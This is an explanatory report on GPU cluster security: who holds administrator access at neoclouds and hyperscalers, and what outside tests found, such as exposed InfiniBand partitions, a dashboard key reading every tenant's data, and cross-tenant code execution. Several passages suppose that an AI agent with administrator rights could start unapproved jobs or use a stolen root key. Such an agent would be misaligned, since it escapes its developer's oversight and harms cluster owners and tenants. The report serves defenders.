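# Security of GPU data centres: administrator access, third-party clouds and unauthorised jobs

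## The parts of a GPU cluster and the companies that own them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the type of chip on which developers train and run many large AI models. A GPU cluster consists of many servers containing these chips, linked by fast networks and shared management software so that they work almost like a single machine. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these clusters to train their models and to answer customers' requests. Most of these developers rent the machines from a compute provider, which may itself rent the building, and sometimes the chips, from someone else.

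Securing such a cluster therefore involves the staff and software of several companies. Its security depends heavily on which of them have administrator access, the right to change a system and its rules as well as use it. Depending on the layer, a person with this access may be able to read other users' stored data or start jobs that nobody approved. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps with limited human supervision) may be able to do the same if it has this access.

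### From the building to the scheduler

The lowest layer is the building, which provides floor space, cooling and electricity. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough power for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Where several customers share a hall, the landlord usually puts each customer's racks in a locked metal cage.

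In April, NVIDIA (2026), the largest vendor of AI chips, published a reference design for a cluster called DGX SuperPOD. Real clusters vary, but most have the same main parts. Each server in the design contains eight Rubin GPUs, ordinary processors and two smaller computers that matter for security. The baseboard management controller, or BMC, lets an administrator control the server remotely even when its main system is off. The data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Storage and control traffic passes through the DPU, and the separation between the two begins there, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*.

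Some providers do without DPUs. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) advised people starting a neocloud (a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs) to remove the two DPUs from the standard server quote. Together with a cheaper processor and less memory, this cut the price of a server from $270,000 to $256,400. They argued that a provider that gives customers whole servers does not need the network virtualisation that a DPU performs. This makes sense on cost, but the switches or something else must then separate the tenants (customers whose work runs on the same provider's machines).

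Three networks run through the cluster. The internal GPU network carries the intermediate results that GPUs exchange when a single model is trained on hundreds or thousands of them. In the clusters that Patel and Nishball described, this network typically gave each GPU 400 gigabits per second. The front-end network, which connects the GPUs to the internet, storage and scheduling software, gave each one 25 to 50 gigabits per second.

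The third network is for administrators only. This "out-of-band" network connects the BMCs, switches, storage appliances and the power equipment in the racks. Administrators use it to reinstall operating systems and monitor temperatures and power draw. According to NVIDIA, ordinary users never need direct access to it. NVIDIA describes the network as physically and logically isolated, but the same document lists it among several virtual networks that share physical equipment, so at least part of the isolation depends on how the switches are configured.

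Storage comes in two main kinds, a slower one for users' home directories and a fast one for large files. The fast storage holds training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the software saves during training. A checkpoint contains the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. NVIDIA shares this storage with every node (server) in the cluster, so every machine can reach the most valuable files over the network, and protecting them depends on file permissions.

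The control plane is the software layer above the hardware that determines what runs where and who may change it. Head nodes store the operating system images and install them on all the other nodes, so whoever controls a head node can change what the GPU servers run. NVIDIA's management software also upgrades firmware and deploys the scheduler, which assigns jobs (units of work that users submit, such as training runs) to machines.

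NVIDIA's *Management Servers* specifies ten machines for the control plane: two for the management software, three for administrators' services, three for ordinary users' services and two login nodes. The management and administrator machines connect directly to the out-of-band network, while the user-service machines and login nodes connect to it only through their remote-management ports.

The two common schedulers are Slurm and Kubernetes, both open source. In December 2025 NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the leading developer of Slurm, and said it would keep the software open and vendor-neutral.

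### The path of a training job

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 64 GPU servers under Slurm. She first connects to a jump host, a gateway machine outside the cluster that belongs to her company's IT department. From there she reaches a login node, which has no GPUs but has Slurm's commands and the shared file systems. She writes a short script that names the program to run, the number of servers and a time limit. She then runs `sbatch`, which sends the script to the Slurm controller on a management server. The command returns immediately while the job goes into a queue, according to NVIDIA's *Managing Slurm*.

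The queue belongs to a partition, Slurm's term for a group of nodes with its own rules. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, these rules can limit a job's size, its running time and who may submit it. Administrators can add limits for each user or account. The job waits until 64 nodes are free and no higher-priority job is ahead of it.

Slurm then runs scripts called prologs, for example to check that the nodes are ready. A small Slurm program on each GPU server manages the job there. The researcher's script runs on the first of the 64 nodes and starts the training processes on all of them. Slurm does not copy files to the nodes automatically, so the processes load their data from the shared storage. They exchange results over the internal GPU network and write checkpoints back to storage. When the training ends, scripts called epilogs clean up the nodes. A database stores the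 job's accounting record.

The machines in a cluster must be able to verify one another's messages. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* instructs administrators to install an authentication service called MUNGE, with the same secret key on every node.

The checks along this path cover the user's identity, the size of the request and the health of the machines. In the standard arrangement that NVIDIA and SchedMD describe, no step checks the script's purpose, and the system treats someone using the researcher's stolen login as the researcher. SchedMD also warns that some parallel programs bypass the scheduler by starting their tasks through ordinary remote login, outside Slurm's monitoring and control. It strongly recommends an add-on for these programs, and a clean-up script that removes leftover tasks when the job ends. A site that skips these steps cannot rely on Slurm's job list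 to show everything its GPUs are running.

### What a tenant rents

How much of this machinery the customer runs depends on the type of rental, and the split of rights also varies with the contract. In a bare metal rental, the customer gets whole physical servers, with no layer of provider software between the customer and the hardware. The customer installs the operating system and often the scheduler.

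A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor on the physical server, and the tenant controls only what is inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor lets the provider enforce separation between tenants, but it also means that everything the tenant does runs on top of the provider's software.

In a managed cluster, the provider sets up the scheduler and storage as well. NVIDIA's *Cluster User Guide* for its DGX Cloud service lists head nodes, login nodes, GPU nodes and two shared storage systems, all ready before the customer starts using the cluster. The forms overlap in practice. For example, Google Cloud's *Submit and monitor jobs with Slurm* describes a managed Slurm cluster whose GPU nodes are virtual machines.

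### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These are the largest hyperscalers, although Meta, unlike the other four, has no cloud business. Epoch AI's newsletter put their share lower, at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. Both figures rely on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and Epoch converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of NVIDIA's H100. The upward trend and the approximate share are more reliable than the exact percentages.

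The owner of a chip is often not its user. The following table combines Epoch AI's estimates of what five developers used in December 2025 with the owners it names in *AI Chip Owners* and in its later work on users.

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
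| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, with some capacity from Google and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, in part with co-owners |

Epoch AI reports that by September 2026, SpaceX was also renting out part of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Both companies compete with SpaceX's own AI division.

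Besides the owners in the table, a data centre developer or outside investors may hold part of a site, as with some of the data centres built for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Meta's planned Hyperion campus. Some companies also resell capacity. Microsoft rents it from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, and Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on neoclouds in October 2024. They also described brokers and marketplaces that own no GPUs, and a couple of dozen small neoclouds with little experience of running data centres. An AI developer that signs with one company may therefore have its model on a second company's servers in a third company's building.

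NVIDIA, the chip vendor, is involved in nearly every such arrangement. It sells the GPUs, the DPUs, many of the switches and the management software. It now owns the main developer of Slurm, has invested in several neoclouds, and rents out clusters under its own name. A serious flaw in one of its products could affect many providers at once.

### What needs protecting, and RAND's five levels

The model weights are the first thing to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that they are the product of all the data, research and computing that went into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND expected to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens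 (word fragments). The developer's usage limits and monitoring would no longer apply. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes are hard to copy unnoticed.

The second concern is the integrity of the work. Somebody who can alter training data, code or a checkpoint can change how the finished model behaves without stealing anything. The computing power also needs protection, because an unapproved job uses up expensive GPU time and lets somebody train or run a model without the cluster owner's knowledge.

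RAND's report deals only with the first of these. It treats integrity and availability as important but out of scope. Its main product is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the attackers a system should be able to withstand. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, least privilege (only the rights that a task needs) |
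| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, restricted software interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data, protection of the weights while in use |
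| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights. The experts judged how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, and RAND used these scores, which are rough averages of opinion, to decide at which level a defence becomes necessary. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

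The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for questions about administrators, because SL2 does not account for insiders at all. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Its example is a company's own employees, but an administrator at a compute provider is in much the same position. The definitions of the levels mention hackers, syndicates, disgruntled employees and states, but not an AI agent that misuses access its developer gave it. The scale concerns theft of model weights, so a high level is only indirect evidence that nobody could run an unapproved job, although least privilege and good logs help against both.

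RAND wrote its benchmarks for AI developers to apply to themselves, but on a rented cluster other companies carry out many of the measures. The landlord or operator employs the guards and sweeps the halls for unauthorised devices, and the provider chooses the hardware. At SL3, RAND asks for supply chain security commensurate with the developer's own, so a developer that claims SL3 for rented machines is also making a claim about the security of every company below it in the chain.

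## Who holds administrator access, according to documents and contracts

The table below shows who usually has administrator rights on each layer of a cluster for bare metal, virtual machines and managed clusters. It draws on published documents from NVIDIA and several cloud companies, and on general practice where they leave gaps, so an individual contract may differ in any row. The last column shows what somebody with these rights could do if there were no further safeguards.

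| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed cluster | What the rights permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Landlord or provider | Landlord or provider | Landlord or provider | Touch the machines, cut their power, remove drives |
| BMC | Provider | Provider | Provider | Switch a server on or off, reinstall its operating system, replace firmware |
| DPU | Provider, and also the tenant if the card trusts the server | Provider | Provider; on bare metal nodes, the same caution applies | Change the separation between tenants, redirect traffic, replace the card's firmware |
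| Hypervisor | None | Provider | Provider, if the nodes are virtual machines | Start, stop or copy virtual machines and read their memory, unless the design prevents it |
| Operating system | Tenant | Tenant inside the virtual machine, provider beneath it | Provider supplies it; the tenant's rights vary | Read the server's memory, start any program, alter local logs |
| Control plane | Tenant, if it installs its own scheduler | Tenant for its scheduler, provider for the service that creates the machines | Provider runs it; the tenant has rights within it | Start or stop jobs on any node, change who may submit them |
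| Storage | Provider, or the tenant if it runs its own | Provider | Provider | Read, copy, replace or delete data and checkpoints, unless the tenant encrypts them with keys that only it holds |
| Monitoring | Provider for hardware, tenant for jobs | Provider for hardware, tenant for jobs | Provider for most of it | See what is running and, with write access, alter or delete central logs |

Even on bare metal, the provider keeps control of the BMC. An engineer with rights to the BMC could replace the tenant's operating system, including its access rules, but this would stop whatever the server was running, so the tenant would probably notice. The tenant is less likely to notice an administrator of the operating system, who can read the server's memory or start another program without interrupting the server's work.

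Most monitoring consists of reading data, which can itself reveal a good deal about a customer's work. A tenant also relies on logs to discover jobs that nobody approved, and somebody who can both start such a job and edit the logs can hide it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) includes in its list of bad designs arrangements that let a provider's employees get privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission.

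### What neoclouds put in writing

Cloud companies usually set out the division of work between themselves and their customers in a document called a shared responsibility model. CoreWeave was by far the largest neocloud when Patel and Nishball surveyed the market in 2024. In the July 2026 version of its documentation, CoreWeave takes responsibility for everything up to and including a working server with its GPUs and drivers, and the customer is responsible for what it runs on that server.

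On this service, CoreWeave operates the scheduler, the database that records the state of the cluster, and the API server, through which users and software make changes to Kubernetes. The customer controls its own namespaces (divisions of the cluster) and can give roles to its users "within the limits CoreWeave sets". If a customer modifies one of CoreWeave's components, CoreWeave's automation changes it back.

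These managed clusters run on bare metal, without a hypervisor, according to CoreWeave's security overview. The term "bare metal" doesn't tell a customer who maintains the operating system. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud*, a sales brief from April 2026, assigns the security of the operating system and GPU drivers to the bare metal customer, but on CoreWeave's managed service, CoreWeave is responsible for both. The customer normally chooses when to install a new version, but CoreWeave can also replace the software itself, as it does when a version reaches the end of its life and it moves the customer's servers to a supported one.

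Crusoe, another large neocloud, also runs the control plane and supplies the operating system images. The main difference from CoreWeave is that Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* gives the customer all roles and authorisation rules inside the cluster, without the reservation in CoreWeave's text. Customers may change the settings of add-ons such as NVIDIA's GPU software, but Crusoe is no longer responsible for an add-on they modify heavily. Crusoe generates the credential file that the customer uses to connect to the cluster and must then keep safe.

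The difference matters less for Crusoe's and CoreWeave's own engineers than for customers. Kubernetes roles restrict people who go through the API server, but they cannot reliably restrict those who operate the server and its database, because those operators could change the roles. On either service, however well a customer writes the rules for its own staff, it still depends on the provider's internal rules for the provider's staff.

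NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a template for its cloud partners, gives the tenant less control than either. The operator controls everything from the building's physical security to the host operating system, virtualisation and orchestration software. The tenant manages its own applications, which run in containers (packages of a program and the files it needs).

All these documents mainly assign work, which is not quite the same as access. CoreWeave recommends its page to customers who want to know who is responsible for a fault before they open a support ticket. It says much less about its own staff. According to its security page, only authorised personnel have access to its infrastructure, on a "strict as-needed and role-based" basis. CoreWeave also says it accesses stored data only as needed for critical operations. Neither statement gives a time limit, a number of approvers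 or a point at which the customer can refuse.

Outsiders other than the provider's staff may also have access. CoreWeave's Kubernetes clusters include CrowdStrike's security software by default. Such software generally needs extensive rights on a server, so a customer should ask who controls its updates and settings.

*ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also published Nanos and colleagues' article, partly describes how CoreWeave manages its servers. Two teams, FleetOps and CloudOps, set up physical servers through CoreWeave's own software, which represents each server as a Kubernetes object even before it is online. This makes it much easier to replace broken machines in a large cluster, but it also means that an administrator of the central software may have influence over many servers without logging in to any of them.

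### Which side the DPU trusts

CoreWeave uses DPUs to separate its bare metal customers from one another. Whether this works depends on the DPU's mode. NVIDIA ships the DPU versions of its BlueField cards in a host-trusted mode, in which the server's administrator also helps to manage the card. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the administrator can then update the card's firmware and change its mode.

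The alternative, zero-trust mode, takes these powers away from the server. It can close the direct link between the server and the DPU's processor, and stop the server from rewriting the firmware, claiming ownership of the network port, or accessing hardware counters and tracing data. Administrators can apply these restrictions individually, so two clusters in zero-trust mode may not have the same restrictions. The mode is turned on or off from the DPU's own operating system or through its management controller, and the server's administrator cannot change it.

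The default is reasonable if a company runs its own cluster, because the same team usually administers the servers and the cards. It can also be acceptable with virtual machines, because the provider still administers the physical server. However, a tenant who escaped from the virtual machine would gain the provider's access to the card.

On bare metal, the tenant normally has root on the server. Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA then trusts by default the same person the provider wants to isolate. That tenant can reach the controls of the DPU, which enforces the separation between tenants. NVIDIA's manual for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that applies the restrictions, describes them as a protection for cases where the host "cannot be considered 'trusted'". This clearly applies to a rented bare metal server.

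A change that one tenant makes to the DPU could also still be there when the provider rents the server to somebody else, because the DPU keeps its software on the card and reinstalling the server's operating system does not replace it. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall the DPU's system and firmware between customers, as well as the server's operating system. In early checks of a handful of providers, they found at least one server with the direct link open.

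CoreWeave's glossary describes its DPUs as fully isolated from the server's processor, which is the aim of zero-trust mode. This isolation protects CoreWeave and its other customers from a tenant with root access, but it does not protect a tenant, such as an AI developer, from CoreWeave, which still controls the DPUs.

### How the largest clouds restrict their own staff

The hyperscalers publish far more detail about their employees' access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone furthest in trying to remove that access. Its Nitro System, introduced in 2017, moves networking, storage and much of the virtualisation work onto separate hardware and leaves only a small hypervisor on the server. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Employees who maintain a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands, none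 of which gives access to customer data. AWS logs and audits these commands.

AWS (2026) added in a presentation that its Service Terms contain the same restrictions, so customers have a contractual promise as well as a technical one. A company statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024) extended the protection to machines with AI chips, covering four families of GPU servers (P4, P5, G5 and G6) and Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips.

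An outside review provides some evidence for these claims beyond AWS's word. According to AWS's summary, the security company NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would compromise the claims, including the claim that no employee can deploy code directly onto the hosts. However, NCC Group reviewed a design, and Amazon's engineers continue to write and release the software that implements it, so customers must trust that the release process works as well as the design does. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shut out the operator, is meant to reduce that trust further.

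Nitro also does not reduce the powers of the customer's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with highly sensitive data build a special machine image to prevent their own staff from accessing that data. The restrictions on Amazon's staff would not stop an employee or AI agent with sufficient rights in a developer's AWS account from starting machines and running jobs.

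Google lets its engineers administer machines but tries to make sure that they rarely do so alone. Under the rules in Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (June 2026), engineers are not permanent members of the most sensitive roles. They request membership when they need it, give a reason and wait for a colleague to approve. Their access then expires, typically in less than a day.

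Most routine work goes through what Google calls safe proxies, tools that accept only a fixed set of commands. An engineer can use one to list how much of a resource is in use without approval, but needs a second person's approval to delete data. Most employees cannot log in to production machines remotely. A few teams that work on low-level systems can, with someone else's approval.

Google makes one exception to the two-person rule. A serious fault could lock everyone out, including the people who approve requests, so Google keeps emergency keys that one person can use alone. It stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of any session in which someone uses them. The exception seems unavoidable, but it means that a small number of people can still act alone.

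Google's rules for software apply more directly to unapproved jobs. On Borg, its internal scheduler, a check called Binary Authorization is meant to stop anyone from running a program or configuring a job without a colleague's review. Google accepts that some work has to run without this check, such as early development and experiments with no sensitive data, because reviews would slow it down too much. AI developers would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because their researchers constantly start experiments with new code.

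These rules cover Google's own infrastructure, and Google does not claim they apply everywhere. Most production services use the strictest versions, and the company records exceptions in a risk register. A developer that rents from Google benefits from these rules when Google's staff maintain the underlying machines, but it has to write its own rules for its own researchers.

### Letting the customer refuse

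Microsoft and Google also ask customers for permission in some cases. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can enable Customer Lockbox. When one of these customers reports a fault, a support engineer first tries to fix it with ordinary tools. If this fails, the engineer requests temporary rights, and an automated service checks how broad the request is and how the engineer signed in. A manager at Microsoft may also have to approve. If the engineer needs direct access to customer data, Microsoft sends the request to the customer, and it expires if the customer doesn't answer within four days.

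Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes a similar service. Google signs each request cryptographically, and the customer can revoke an approval while it is active.

Both services have exceptions for emergencies. Microsoft need not ask the customer when it must act urgently to restore a service or investigate a security incident. It also does not ask if an engineer comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, or if a legal authority demands the data. Directions on Microsoft (2026) listed the same exceptions in April and noted that a global administrator must switch the feature on for the whole organisation.

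During an urgent outage, Google may automatically approve its engineers' requests to access a customer's data without the customer's consent. Google Cloud says that its tools log this access and that customers of supported services can see the logs. Automatic approval is off for some of its European and sovereign cloud packages. Google may also investigate a machine on its own initiative, for example when it detects signs that malware is mining bitcoin there.

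These approvals concern access to customer data, which Microsoft says most of its operations and support work does not need. An engineer may therefore use administrator rights to restart a server or change a network setting on the customer's machines without ever triggering a request. Customer approval is quite useful against theft of a developer's model weights, but less useful against unauthorised use of computing power, which need not involve reading the customer's files.

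### What is public about AI developers' terms

The arrangements above are what providers offer customers in general, but the largest AI developers can negotiate. Nanos and colleagues write that frontier labs take bare metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies and generally give the neocloud operator read-only access. SemiAnalysis is in a good position to know, because it interviews both providers and their customers for its ratings. But it names no lab and cites no contract for this claim, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

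An operator with read-only access to the developer's systems can watch for faults but cannot start a job through the scheduler. Somebody still has to replace failed parts and restart servers that have stopped responding, which normally requires the BMC or physical access. The arrangement therefore probably removes the provider's everyday rights on the upper layers of the table but leaves many of its rights on the lower layers.

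CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which CoreWeave filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is subtitled "Bare Metal Environment". CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has separate exhibits on security standards and data protection.

A title or a list of exhibits is not enough to infer much about root access. CoreWeave also left parts of the OpenAI agreement out of the public filing, on the grounds that they were confidential and not material, meaning not important to investors. A clause about who may use the management network could easily be immaterial in that sense, even if it is very important to security.

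Developers may also have different terms with each owner. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic, which already used machines from Amazon and Google, had signed a multiyear deal with CoreWeave. A strict rule in a developer's contract with one owner would not protect a copy of its model on another owner's machines.

There is also little public information about the results. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, noted that the labs' positions on RAND's scale were not publicly stated anywhere. She estimated that most were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads a task force on SL5 and speaks with these companies, but her estimate was an informal judgement in May 2025 and may well be out of date.

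Even a complete set of contracts would show only what people are supposed to do. Staff may keep access rights after they change jobs, and an emergency procedure may become routine. Outside testers have found misconfigured networks, servers and dashboards at neoclouds, so there is good reason not to assume that written rules are followed.

### An illustrative count

A small example with invented numbers shows how these arrangements add up. A developer rents three clusters from three owners:

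- Cluster A is bare metal from a neocloud. The owner's staff can read monitoring data but cannot log in to the servers. Eight of its engineers can use the BMCs.
- Cluster B consists of virtual machines from a hyperscaler with rules like Google's. Twenty engineers can obtain temporary rights with a colleague's approval, and two people have emergency keys that work without it.
- Cluster C is a managed Kubernetes cluster from a second neocloud. Twenty-five engineers run the control plane and ten others can use the BMCs, all with permanent rights.

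For simplicity, nobody works on more than one cluster.

| People who could start a job | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's researchers | 200 | 150 | 100 | 450 |
| Developer's administrators | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Owner's staff, acting alone | 8 | 2 | 35 | 45 |
| Owner's staff, with a colleague's approval | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 218 | 178 | 139 | 535 |
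| Not bound by the developer's rules | 8 | 22 | 35 | 65 |

Of the 535 people, 65 (about 12%) work for the owners. If the developer decides that a second employee must approve every large job, its schedulers can enforce this for the 450 researchers. The 20 administrators must obey the rule as employees, though some may be able to switch it off. The developer can influence the 65 outsiders only through its contracts with the owners.

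The outsiders also differ in how visible their activity would be. On cluster A, the eight engineers would have to reinstall a server before running anything on it, and the server would drop out of the developer's scheduler. On cluster C, the 25 control plane engineers could start a job in the researchers' scheduler, where it might look like any other job.

Cluster C has the fewest people but the most outsiders. If its owner adopted cluster B's approval rule for all 35 of those outsiders, the number of outsiders who could act alone on any of the three clusters would fall from 45 to 10. Across the three clusters, 65 outsiders might still be able to start a job, but 55 of them would need a colleague's help.

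The count leaves out software, which can have the same rights as people. The automation that repairs a managed cluster needs permission to change it, and anyone who controls the automation can use that permission too. If the developer gave an AI agent an administrator account on each cluster, the total would rise by three, and the developer's rules would restrict those agents only as far as its software could enforce them.

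## What outside tests of rented GPU clusters found

From April to July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 GPU clusters from 25 providers for the third round of its ClusterMAX ratings. Nanos and colleagues reported the security findings in August. The testers had the access of an ordinary customer, so they could check whether one tenant could reach another's systems or data.

The testers ran a program that compares the software on a cluster with the minimum versions in public security bulletins. They examined how each provider configured its networks, storage, dashboards and control plane. They also interviewed customers and providers about things a customer can't check, such as how a provider updates its firmware.

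The testers looked only for flaws that were already public, in some cases for more than three years. When a demonstration required entering another customer's environment, they used a second account of their own. Earlier rounds had mostly checked software versions, so the longer list of faults in 2026 doesn't show that providers have become worse.

### Other tenants on the internal network

Many clusters use InfiniBand, a fast alternative to Ethernet, for the internal GPU network. Different customers' servers often connect to the same switches, so the provider has to configure the network to keep them apart. On InfiniBand it does this with partition keys, numbers that assign each device to one or more groups called partitions. Two servers can exchange data only if they share a partition.

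Every device also belongs to a default partition. NVIDIA advises providers to create a separate partition for each tenant and to make ordinary servers only "limited" members of the default one. A limited member can communicate with full members, such as the management software, but not with other limited members.

One provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. The testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, which revealed other customers and some of the provider's internal partitions, and they stopped the test there. The provider had also misconfigured the key that protects sensitive requests to the network's central directory. This test probably took place in November 2025, before the main round.

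The testers told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the directory key. These changes may not be enough because, according to NVIDIA, the directory also accepts untrusted requests. NVIDIA says a stricter mode limits what these requests can obtain, but it is off by default.

At another provider, the testers' servers were full members of both their own partition and the default one. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network, but their own four servers could not reach one another in an InfiniBand connection test. A customer would soon complain about that failure, but a provider could easily overlook a few hundred extra names in a directory for a long time because they inconvenience nobody.

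The provider with the 80 visible nodes had also not set a management key, which stops unauthorised machines from changing the settings of network devices. NVIDIA's guidelines call for a separate key on each port, and its profile for bare metal clouds turns on all keys of this type with random starting values. NVIDIA says that the separation between tenants then no longer relies on software on the server, which a tenant with root access could circumvent.

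The testers did not read another customer's data over this network in either case. Hostnames mainly help an intruder learn who else is there. The missing management key is potentially more serious, because someone who can change the network's settings may be able to remove the separation between customers.

### One key for all the monitoring data, another for all the servers

A third provider gave the testers a dashboard that showed their own four servers and one that belonged to somebody else. After reporting this, they looked further and found that the provider separated customers only in what the dashboard displayed. The dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements.

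The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the tests took place. The testers could see how busy each tenant's GPUs were, how much storage it used in each directory, and the names of its Slurm projects and Kubernetes workloads. Some tenants were resellers, and the data showed their customers too.

The database should have ensured that each tenant's key returned only that tenant's data, however the dashboard was set up. The provider should also keep its internal logs in a separate system. The provider fixed the fault within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix.

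The testers did not list any model weights or training data among what they saw, and a key for reading measurements does not normally let anyone start a job. But project names can reveal what a company is working on. The usage data also showed that many of the GPUs were idle, which would help someone looking for machines to misuse.

On the cluster with the 80 visible nodes, the provider confirmed that its own infrastructure key gave access to every node without a password. Any employee, intruder or AI agent with a copy of that key would have had root access to all of them. The servers also had no active firewall to limit connections between them.

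The missing safeguard here is a limit on what one credential can do and how long it remains valid. NVIDIA's *security and identity management* requirements for AI clouds call for multifactor authentication on every administrative interface and for audit logs that providers keep for at least 30 days. A single permanent key without a password would probably not meet the authentication requirement. Giving each engineer a separate, short-lived credential would reduce the damage from a theft and make it easier to tell who had logged in.

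### Several faults that combined

The most serious result came from a provider that used vCluster, a program that gives each customer what looks like its own Kubernetes cluster on shared infrastructure. Kubernetes namespaces alone do not strongly isolate customers who distrust one another. According to vCluster's documentation, cloud providers should therefore use "private nodes", which run each customer's work on its own servers. This provider chose shared nodes, and its customers also shared parts of the control plane.

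The testers could see the names of other customers' namespaces and details of the physical machines, which prompted them to look further. They found several faults, each with a well-known fix.

| Fault | Correct setting |
|---|---|
| Customers shared servers and parts of the control plane | Separate servers and a separate control plane for each customer |
| Network connections between customers' workloads were open | Block all connections by default and allow only those that a workload needs |
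| The kubelet, the program on each server that carries out the control plane's instructions, was accessible from the public internet | Allow access only from the provider's management systems |
| Software was more than two years out of date | Follow security bulletins and install updates promptly |
| Machines went from one customer to the next without a fresh installation | Reinstall the operating system and firmware between customers |

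Together, these faults gave the testers three possible ways to obtain another customer's credentials and run code in its environment. They built a demonstration of one in an afternoon. The provider set up a second account for them, and they ran code in it from their first account.

This finding is the closest to an unauthorised job because code that runs in another tenant's environment can use that tenant's machines under that tenant's identity. The provider's records may then attribute the work to the victim.

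One of the real customers on the same infrastructure was a prominent company that sells access to AI models. The testers did not attack it, but an intruder could have read its users' prompts or changed the models' answers. Some users connect such models to AI agents that run commands on the users' computers, so an altered answer could have harmed people who were not customers of the GPU provider.

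The provider needed several reminders and took a few months to fix everything, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following recommendations that were already available.

### Why the same flaw was harmless at some providers

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake immediately exposes one tenant to another. Their container tests show the difference a second layer of protection makes.

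Containers on the same machine share one operating system kernel, while each virtual machine has its own, which usually makes it a stronger barrier. At several providers, a test program escaped its container and gained root access to the machine underneath, using a flaw in NVIDIA's container software that NVIDIA had already fixed in version 1.17.8. But that machine was itself a virtual machine, so the testers had gained more control over their own rented environment and still faced another barrier between them and the provider's other customers.

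The same flaw would be much worse at a provider that separates customers only by container, because root access to the underlying server would give the intruder control over the other customers' containers on it. The dashboard had no second layer of this kind, so a single key exposed every customer.

The testers did not try to break out of the virtual machine in this case, so they did not measure how strong that second layer was. Virtual machines can fail too. Cybernews' *KVM sandbox fail* reported in October that the cloud company Vercel had confirmed a previously unknown escape from KVM, the software behind much of the cloud's virtualisation. Still, an attacker is less likely to escape both a container and a virtual machine on the same server than to escape either one.

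A cluster running outdated software probably has a published flaw, but testers cannot tell from the version alone whether an intruder could reach the flaw or what the intruder would gain. Some suppliers also repair old versions without changing the main version number, so a system can look more vulnerable than it is.

Results varied even within a single company. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks on two pieces of container software, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum. In a different set of four checks, Azure passed all four and an unnamed provider in ClusterMAX's Bronze tier failed all four.

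Only a handful of the neoclouds had an automated system for following security bulletins. Most of the others updated their software monthly or less often. NVIDIA tells members of one of its programmes about flaws before publishing them. SemiAnalysis recommends that providers join, because attackers can start working on an exploit the day a flaw is published.

### A scan of the public internet

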